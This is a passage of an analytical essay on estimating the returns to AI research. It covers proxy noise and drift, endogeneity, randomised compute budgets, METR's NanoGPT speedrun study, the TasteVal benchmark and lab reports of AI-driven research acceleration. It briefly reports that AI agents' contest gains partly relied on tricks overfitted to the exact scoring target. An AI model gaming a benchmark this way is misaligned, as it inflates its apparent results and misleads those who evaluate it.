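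Erdil and colleagues used much vaguer priors on λ and β, which together put 90% of the probability for r between 0.027 and 37.5. The single update for computer vision narrowed that range to 0.82–2.42, but the exponents stayed very uncertain, with λ anywhere from 0.29 to 6.0.

Much of the narrowing comes from a less visible part of the prior, in which Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency probably began the period growing at close to its balanced rate, which is r times the growth of effort. The growth ratio rests on the same assumption, so the Bayesian median of 1.44 is unsurprisingly almost equal to the ratio of 1.45. The assumption was badly wrong for Stockfish.

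Computer vision probably violated the balanced-growth assumption less than chess did, because its effort grew much faster. The number of authors increased nearly 600-fold, so almost all the accumulated effort was recent, regardless of how much the field started with. If λ is 1 and the field began with only a third of the accumulated effort that balanced growth implies, r falls from 1.45 to about 1.2. This correction is much smaller than the one for chess, but large enough to matter for a forecast.

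The prior has more influence when there was less progress to observe. Efficiency in computer vision rose about 10,000-fold, and the updated estimate of r was almost equal to the growth ratio. In linear programming, efficiency rose only ninefold in 20 years. The growth ratio was 1.51, but the updated median for r was 1.08, close to the prior median of 1. Erdil and colleagues note that, under their update, a low r tends to explain part of any slower-than-expected progress.

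They still prefer Bayesian updating to the bare ratio because updating gives a range. But one observation is not enough to test whether the model fits, so the range leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

### American productivity as a warning

The American economy has a much longer record. Bloom and colleagues measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. They measured effort as investment in research and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of college-educated men. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew at 1.41% a year and effort at 5.15%, so the growth ratio is 0.27. The published version of their paper implies 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues' maximum-likelihood fit gives 0.245.

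The similarity of the three answers is less reassuring than it looks, because efficiency and effort have a correlation of 0.974 in these data. With a correlation that high, the 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three uncorrelated ones would. The fit gives a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51).

Erdil and colleagues also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of the fits, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Because r is a ratio of two estimates this uncertain, its standard error was 17.4. Keeping only the fits with a positive λ reduced the standard error to 0.056, with a median r of 0.25.

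The value near 0.25 is therefore fairly precise if research effort drives productivity. But the same data failed the earlier test against λ = 0, so they give little reason to think it does. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research drove American productivity must believe it for reasons independent of these data.

### The dispute over Bloom and colleagues

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. American productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled. Recessions and badly allocated resources can lower measured productivity, and free products such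 as Wikipedia are barely counted in it.

Later evidence supports part of this criticism. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 years of patents at American firms. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents did not explain fell.

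Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure of the rise. Counting only patents that later inventors built on, the ratio tripled. Asterisk's explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding firms with good technology. If so, an estimate of r based on productivity understates the returns to discovery. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because changes in patent law can affect how many inventions firms patent.

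This dispute mainly weakens the case for applying the 0.25 figure to AI. Machine learning researchers measure efficiency on the models themselves, which leaves less room for a gap between inventing something and using it.

Researchers also disagree about what it means for ideas to get "harder" to find. An OECD chapter illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from roughly 100 to 150. Critics can say that ideas got no harder to find, because each year's research added the same amount. Bloom and colleagues would point out that annual yield growth slowed from 1.5% to 1%.

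Both descriptions give the same β in the Jones law. Yields rose by half while the growth rate fell by a third, so β is 1, and r is 1 if λ is 1. The growth ratio is undefined here because effort didn't grow, which makes the denominator zero.

Guzey and colleagues make a similar point about the whole economy, where productivity has grown linearly rather than exponentially since 1950. Bloom and colleagues reply that this strengthens their case, since exponential growth in research has then produced only linear growth in productivity. The correction formula supports their reply. Linear growth means a falling growth rate, so the growth ratio of 0.27 is, if anything, too high.

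For computer chips, the disagreement is over how much research effort grew. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate was an 18-fold rise. Guzey and colleagues reduce this to 8-fold by excluding research unrelated to semiconductors, and then to 4-fold by assuming that half of the remaining research served other uses. Bloom and colleagues had also tried the first adjustment. If the average researcher's talent had also declined fourfold, effort would not have grown.

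Bloom and colleagues ask in reply whether anyone really believes that the effective number of chip researchers was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues agree that this is implausible and offer the calculation only to show how fragile the 18-fold figure is. Every one of these corrections raises the estimate of r. The 18-fold rise implies an r of about 5 and the 4-fold rise about 11, both far above the threshold.

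Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues compare each period's growth with the researchers at work in that same period. In agriculture, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises yields over many later years and gradually loses its value. As with lags in outside research, dividing by the latest growth in effort makes r too high if funding has recently slowed. The Jones law has no term for this loss of value, so fitting cumulative effort corrects only part of the problem.

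### Random noise

Errors that vary randomly from year to year affect the estimate differently from errors that keep growing in one direction. In a regression with a single input, random noise in that input shrinks the estimated slope. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto show that the estimated slope approaches the true slope times the input's reliability, which is the share of the measured variation that reflects the real quantity. A reliability of 0.98 would therefore shrink the slope by only 2%.

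The Jones law has two inputs, efficiency and effort, and they usually rise together. The estimated λ is then the true λ multiplied by

(reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in measured effort that efficiency can predict. Suppose R² is 0.95 and reliability is 0.98. Only 5% of the variation in effort is left to estimate λ from, and noise makes up 2 of those 5 percentage points. The regression recovers 60% of the true λ.

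American productivity is close to this case, since a correlation of 0.974 means an R² of about 0.95. If reliability were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the estimate would be less than 3% of the true λ. Failing to find a significant effect of research is therefore weak evidence that research has no effect, because slightly noisy data would produce the same result.

Noise biases the estimate of r less than the estimate of λ. Under balanced growth, it shrinks the estimates of λ and β by the same proportion, so their ratio, r, is unchanged. When progress is slowing, the estimate of λ shrinks more than that of β, and the estimate of r is too low. As a rough illustration with the Stockfish exponents, if the test counts had a reliability of 0.9 and an R² of 0.5, the regression would recover 80% of λ, and an estimated r of 0.83 would correspond to a true value of about 0.95. When progress is speeding up,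 the estimate of r is too high.

Separately, noise in measured efficiency biases the estimate of r downward. If one year's figure is too high by chance, measured growth is too fast up to that year and too slow after it. A large β would also produce slow growth after high efficiency, so the regression overestimates β and underestimates r.

### Proxy drift

Collecting more years of data doesn't help with proxy drift, such as a steady rise in papers per researcher. Suppose efficiency grows at 0.90 a year and true effort at 0.60, so r is 1.5. In one case, the final year's count of researchers is accidentally 20% too high. In the other, the count grows 0.06 a year faster than true effort throughout.

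| Length of record | r with a 20% error in the final year | r with drift of 0.06 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 10 years | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 30 years | 1.48 | 1.36 |

A three-year record is too short to distinguish accidental error from drift. Over 30 years, the accidental error almost disappears, but the drift has the same effect as it does over three. Outside research causes the same kind of persistent error if it grows faster or slower than the counted research.

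A regression doesn't remove drift either. If efficiency rises steadily, the extra growth in measured effort looks like research getting harder. The regression estimates λ correctly but overestimates β, and r comes out at 1.36 again. Adding a time trend would absorb the drift in principle, but efficiency usually follows a time trend so closely that the regression can't separate their effects.

A narrow statistical interval therefore does not show that drift is small. The interval reflects random variation in the series, so a smooth series with a large drift will produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

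### Short windows

Short records are noisy, and they may also give an r that is too low as a guide to several years of growth. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplicated work and talent shortages hurt most when research expands suddenly, and that λ may be higher in the long run than in the short run. Economists have not agreed on a value for either. A fit that relies on month-to-month changes may pick up the short-run λ. The Stockfish estimate may have this weakness, because it relies on detailed data to separate the exponents.

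Delays between research and its results also matter more when the record is short. If an experiment run this year improves next year's model, a third of the progress in a three-year record comes from research done before the record began.

### Effort that follows progress

People often put more effort into a field because it is already advancing quickly. Suppose the true λ is 0.4, and a lucky discovery doubles the progress from any given amount of effort. Researchers respond by raising their effort by 50%. Progress is then 2 × 1.5^0.4 = 2.35 times what it was, and a regression that doesn't control for the discovery would estimate λ at 2.1.

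The bias can also have the opposite sign. Suppose progress per unit of effort halves, and a company that has promised its customers steady improvement doubles its research to compensate. Progress still falls by about a third, so the regression gives a λ of −0.6. Chip makers that treated Moore's law as a target may have behaved this way.

Economists call this problem endogeneity. The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues found no convincing instrument for Stockfish, so they warn that the evidence for an effect of testing could disappear under a better analysis. An unexpected failure of the testing computers might work as an instrument. For an AI lab, the equivalent could be a construction accident that delays a data centre, provided the lab hadn't chosen the site or schedule because of how its research was going.

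Endogeneity affects the growth ratio less directly, because the ratio uses only long-run averages, but it still affects which fields researchers study. Fields with good records of progress tend to be ones that attracted effort because they were advancing, and their r may be higher than a typical field's.

### An order for the tests

Some checks make others unnecessary, so the order can save work.

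1. **Compare the proxy with no proxy.** Fit the law once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, and see which predicts data left out of the fit better. Choose the proxy beforehand, because about one in 20 useless proxies will pass a 5% test by luck. Where there are too few observations to run the test, as with lab records, any value of r assumes that the measured effort matters.

2. **Calculate the effective number of observations.** Multiply the number of periods by 1 − ρ². If only a handful are left, a failure in the first test is weak evidence against the proxy, and the data can support an estimate of r at most, not separate values of λ and β.

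3. **Check whether efficiency growth changed.** If it was steady, the growth ratio is good enough and a more elaborate fit will add little. If growth slowed, the ratio is too high, and if it sped up, the ratio is too low. In either case it is better to fit the law to cumulative effort, or at least to apply the correction with several values of β.

4. **Estimate the noise from a second proxy.** The two need separate sources of error. Staff numbers from company filings and from online profiles would do, but papers and authors from the same catalogue share many mistakes, so their agreement overstates reliability.

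5. **Recalculate r with drift in both directions.** Set the size of the drift from outside evidence, such as a sample of papers that someone has read, because the fit itself contains almost no information about it. If a plausible drift moves r across 1, the estimate doesn't settle the question of acceleration, however small its standard error.

6. **Move the effort series in time.** Try delays of one, two and three years. Then reverse the test and see whether past progress predicts later effort. If it does, some of the measured relation probably runs from progress to effort, and the fitted λ should not go into a forecast of what extra AI researchers would achieve.

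## Replacing proxies with experiments and lab records

More years of data don't remove a steady drift in a proxy, and lab records are too short to separate λ from β. An experimenter could avoid both problems by setting research effort directly and measuring the resulting progress. Labs could also publish many of the quantities that outsiders now have to guess.

### Randomised research budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. Random budgets remove a bias that would affect comparisons of existing teams. Labs normally give the most chips to the projects that look most promising, so those comparisons would credit compute with progress that came from better ideas. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise research labour as well.

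Such a study would mainly settle the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This value determines whether a growing AI workforce could keep speeding up research on a fixed number of chips. Estimates based on prices range from about zero to 2.6. The table gives a team's pace of progress relative to a team with a normal budget, assuming compute has a weight of 0.6 in research effort and λ is 0.6.

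| Budget | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| Twice the researchers | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Twice both | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Ten times the researchers | 1.31 | 1.74 | 2.11 |

Doubling budgets would reveal little about σ, because the predicted pace is nearly the same for different values of σ. Distinguishing σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 by two standard errors would take about 1,200 teams at each budget if only the number of researchers doubled, and about 16 if it rose tenfold. These figures assume that identically funded teams differ in pace with a standard deviation of about 40%, and that the experimenter already knows λ and the weight.

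No lab will hire ten times as many people for an experiment, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as a cheaper substitute. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* shows that this is practical. It reports 153 runs by 18 models on a small training problem, with eight chips and up to eight days per run. Those runs compared models, but varying the number of agents and chips in the same setup would give an estimate of σ for AI labour, which is the σ that matters for the feedback loop. However, copies of the same agent may have the same ideas. Adding agents would then stop helping, and the experimenter might mistake this for a shortage of compute.

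### Three questions for managers

A survey would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Suppose the answers are 20% for doubling researchers, 25% for doubling compute and 55% for doubling both. Doubling both inputs doubles effort, so λ is log₂ 1.55, or 0.63. The separate answers correspond to exponents of 0.26 for researchers and 0.32 for compute, which gives compute a weight of 0.55. If σ were 1, the joint gain would be a factor of 1.2 × 1.25, or 1.5. The actual factor of 1.55 is larger, so the inputs are complements.

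If the managers had said 45% instead of 55%, their answers would imply that the inputs are substitutes. Guesses rounded to the nearest 5% are too coarse to support that distinction, so the survey seems more useful for estimating λ and the weights than σ. One advantage of the survey over cost shares is that its answers are still meaningful when a lab can't hire all the people it wants.

### Whether small-scale findings hold at large scale

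Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. The answer would show whether a lab with fixed compute could rely on small experiments, and how much weight an estimator should give to ideas from universities. An experimenter could take 40 changes that saved compute in a small run and retest each with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute. The experimenter should also retest some changes that failed in the small run, to catch methods that start to help only at large scale.

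At least one idea from a small-scale contest has clearly worked in a much larger model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes Muon, a training algorithm that came out of NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon cut the training time of the contest's 124-million-parameter model by 21%, and developers have since used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. This one success doesn't show how many other contest ideas failed at larger scales.

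Cost limits who can run these tests. A contest run uses eight H100 chips for about 86 seconds, which costs roughly 50 cents at $2.50 per chip-hour. Retesting 40 changes with a thousand times the compute per run would cost about $19,000, which a university could afford. With a million times the compute, it would cost $19 million. A single run the size of GPT-4.5's would cost about $390 million under Epoch AI's mid-range assumptions, so only a few companies could run tests at that scale, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

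### What a 1% improvement costs on NanoGPT

*Expenditure Horizon* (2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, uses the same contest to measure the returns to human and AI effort in dollars. Contestants try to reduce the time eight H100s need to train the model to a fixed text-prediction error. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

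The contest publishes code but not hours of work. METR therefore interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and produced a total improvement of 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and multiplied the results by 1.58 because the model's estimates for the six known records were too low. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

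The early records had cost only about $200 per 1%, because contestants were mostly importing techniques that other people had invented. The cost rose once they ran out of techniques to import, so someone who looked only at the contest would wrongly conclude that ideas had become twelve times harder to find.

After that, the cost of each 1% improvement stayed surprisingly flat as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Efficiency doubled over that range. In the Jones law, a doubling makes each further improvement 2^β times as expensive, so the flat cost implies that β was close to zero and r was very high. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

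The same data can also give a low r. Between the end of the early imports and April 2026, cumulative spending rose from about $50,000 to $250,000 while training time fell by 57%. Efficiency grew by 0.84 log units and cumulative effort by 1.61, so if λ is 1, r is about 0.5. If contestants also drew on $1 million of relevant outside research, cumulative effort grew only from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, and r is 4.8. Even for a problem with a public record of every improvement, the estimate of r depends on how much earlier research is included in cumulative effort.

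An experimenter could try to measure β directly by giving one team an old version of some code and an equal team the current version. If the current version is four times as efficient and its team improves it half as fast, β is 0.5. But the team with the old version must not know about the later improvements. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, one of them proposed applying "known speedrun improvements" and named some. Human experts would also know about later improvements.

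METR's main agent runs started from a March 2026 record. Each of the six models had a budget of up to $10,000 for its running costs and experiments. METR calculated each model's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people would for the same money.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
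|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models cut training time by about 1.5% and 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains, because the rest relied on tricks too closely fitted to the exact target. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. These contributions are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort over the contest's history.

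These results may not generalize to frontier labs. A two-minute test with a clear score suits agents unusually well, so they look better on it than they would on a slow and expensive frontier experiment. But the results could also understate how useful agents are, because METR tested them working alone, while labs pair them with researchers, and newer models have come out since. The contest is also a poor guide to compute bottlenecks. One of the two contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

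### Why a second agent adds less than the first

If an agent can match $3,300 of human work, running it twice might seem to be worth $6,600. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model explains why it isn't. Improvements are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them eventually, while an agent picks quickly but can reach only the low ones. The share still on the tree is

h e^(−a·x_H − b·x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−a·x_H)

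where h is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for h, but λ already has another meaning in the Jones law.)

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples, and one run picks most of those, with b·x_A equal to 2. The run clears 26% of the tree. A human team with a·x_H equal to 0.3 would also clear 26%, so the two would score the same on a test. A second identical period of human work would clear another 19%, but a second agent run would clear only 3.5%.

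An agent's progress slows once the improvements within its reach have been found, which makes r harder to estimate. Counting every agent run as a fixed amount of human labour overstates the growth in effort after that point, so the estimate of r is too low. Measuring progress just after a new model comes out captures the improvements that model has newly put within reach, and so overstates how long the pace can last. An agent's measured value also depends on whether other agents have already worked on the problem. METR's starting record included some AI contributions, which probably shortened the horizons.

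Cunningham and Shetty support the model with cases in which agents found real but shallow improvements. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%. AI also made contributions to NanoGPT of about 1% each through standard engineering, such as replacing slow loops with library calls.

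The model allows for a self-sustaining loop, in which each layer of simple improvements makes the next agent good enough to reach a larger layer, and progress accelerates. Whether this happens depends on how many simple improvements remain in each layer, which nobody has measured. Aggregate progress could also look smooth despite the jumps, since companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to refine.

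### How well models use experimental compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experimental compute a researcher needs to reach a given result. If better judgement lets a lab learn as much from fewer experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits its research less.

The experiment uses eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, which were written for it and kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task is the baseline. A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 2.

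The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, when a slightly better result corresponds to many hours of compute. The three-month doubling may therefore not be the speed at which AI research is improving.

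The tasks also have a quick, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted the harder version, so the comparison is unfair to the models. The benchmark also doesn't test how well models choose which problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions.

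In a side experiment relevant to σ, they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the total cost rose by 53%. That would mean AI labour can partly replace experiments, but the interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, or no effect.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put a deliberately naive extrapolation of their trend into the AI Futures Model, the estimated probability that improving research judgement alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They assumed that judgement improves as fast on frontier research as on eight tasks that fit on a single chip.

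### What labs report about their own speed

Labs could in principle observe the feedback loop directly, and some of their leaders say it is already operating. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). To use such a statement in an estimate, a forecaster would need to know how much the loop sped up research.

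The amount of coding that a lab has automated is a poor guide to how much AI has sped up its research. If writing code is a fifth of the work of research and AI makes it instant, research speeds up by at most 25%.

In METR's survey, 349 technical workers reported a median productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's engineers reported a gain of about fourfold in a separate survey. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from a similar figure that the gain for individual researchers is above twofold.

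Cunningham and colleagues compared the fourfold figure with their condition for a self-sustaining loop. With r at 1 and the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must add more than 1/6.5, or 0.154, to the log of research effort, which is the 15% threshold. They count a 16-point rise starting in February 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was roughly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or 1.09, per point, so each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold.

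That result is sensitive to how one reads the evidence. The table uses natural logarithms, in which the 9% is 0.087.

| Reading of the evidence | Growth in effort per point |
|---|---|
| All research effort rose fourfold over 16 points | 0.087 |
| All research effort rose twofold over 16 points | 0.043 |
| Only staff became four times as productive, with a weight of one third | 0.029 |
| Half of the fourfold gain came in the last four points (those points alone) | 0.173 |
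| TasteVal multiplier, with a weight of two thirds for compute | 0.100 |
| Threshold if r is 1 | 0.154 |
| Threshold if r is 2.1 | 0.073 |

The back-loaded case is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise as models improve. The TasteVal row comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the multiplier doubled every 4.6 index points. That row applies only where models already design experiments better than a lab's own researchers, because otherwise the lab would keep using their designs. The last row uses Ho's guess of tenfold yearly software progress, with effort still tripling. At that value of r, the fourfold self-report would be enough, so disagreement over the speed of software progress matters here as much as disagreement over productivity.

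Self-reports probably overstate the gain. Workers have to compare their output with an imagined week without AI, and they can get even the direction wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment which found that AI made engineers less productive. Workers also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose someone spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week using AI on tasks that would have taken 30 hours by hand. Measured by the hours the work would have taken without AI, the week's output is 65/40, or about 1.6 times normal. If 20 of those 30 hours were for tasks worth half as much per hour as their usual work, the output is worth only about 1.4 times normal. Finally, research needs chips as well as people, so a more productive engineer may just spend longer waiting for chips.

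METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence as well as surveys. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

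This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up a frontier lab, and it is newer than the 9% calculation, but it does not show a self-sustaining loop. A doubling of research effort passes the 0.154 threshold only if it came from a capability gain of 4.5 points or less. Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly at the time, whereas a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without more chips. Outsiders can't check whether AI caused the speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

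### Records that labs could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most. Labs already hold much of it.

| Record | What it would fix |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of each year's methods, measured at several model sizes | The growth rate of output, and how much of it depends on scale |
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Outsiders' guesses when they separate software progress from compute |
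| Research staff by role and seniority | Headcounts that include sales staff or hide a change in experience |
| Experimental compute by year and research area | The growth and cost share of the largest input |
| Compute that runs AI systems doing research | An input that most estimates leave out, and the strength of the feedback |
| Total research spending, with the lab's own price index | The lack of a suitable price index for AI research |
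| Spending on data | Progress that estimators credit to staff and compute |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Reliance on workers' impressions of their own productivity |

The first record would be the most valuable, because r varies more across the competing estimates of software progress than it would change under most corrections to the input data. A lab could produce this record by training models with last year's methods and with this year's, then comparing how much compute each set of methods needs to reach the same score.

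Anthropic described its redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Labs could publish most of these records without raising that problem. The growth ratio uses only growth rates and cost shares, so a lab could publish an index with its first year set to 100. Experimental compute of 100, 260 and 700 in three successive years is enough to estimate g_I without revealing how many chips the lab has.

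### When the data are right and the model is wrong

Ho and Whitfill want more experiments, but they warn that even good data can be fitted to a bad model. The Jones law, for example, puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Real experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come before others, so a trial with ten times as many agents can't show what a million would do.

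Returns can also disappear as AI runs out of gains to make in the part of the problem it is good at. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute use is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process starts with half of the compute, a tenfold reduction in the one AI can improve raises overall efficiency by 82%. A second tenfold reduction adds only 9%. A perfectly randomised experiment during the first reduction would measure high returns to AI research, and a forecaster who extended them to the second would greatly overestimate the gain.
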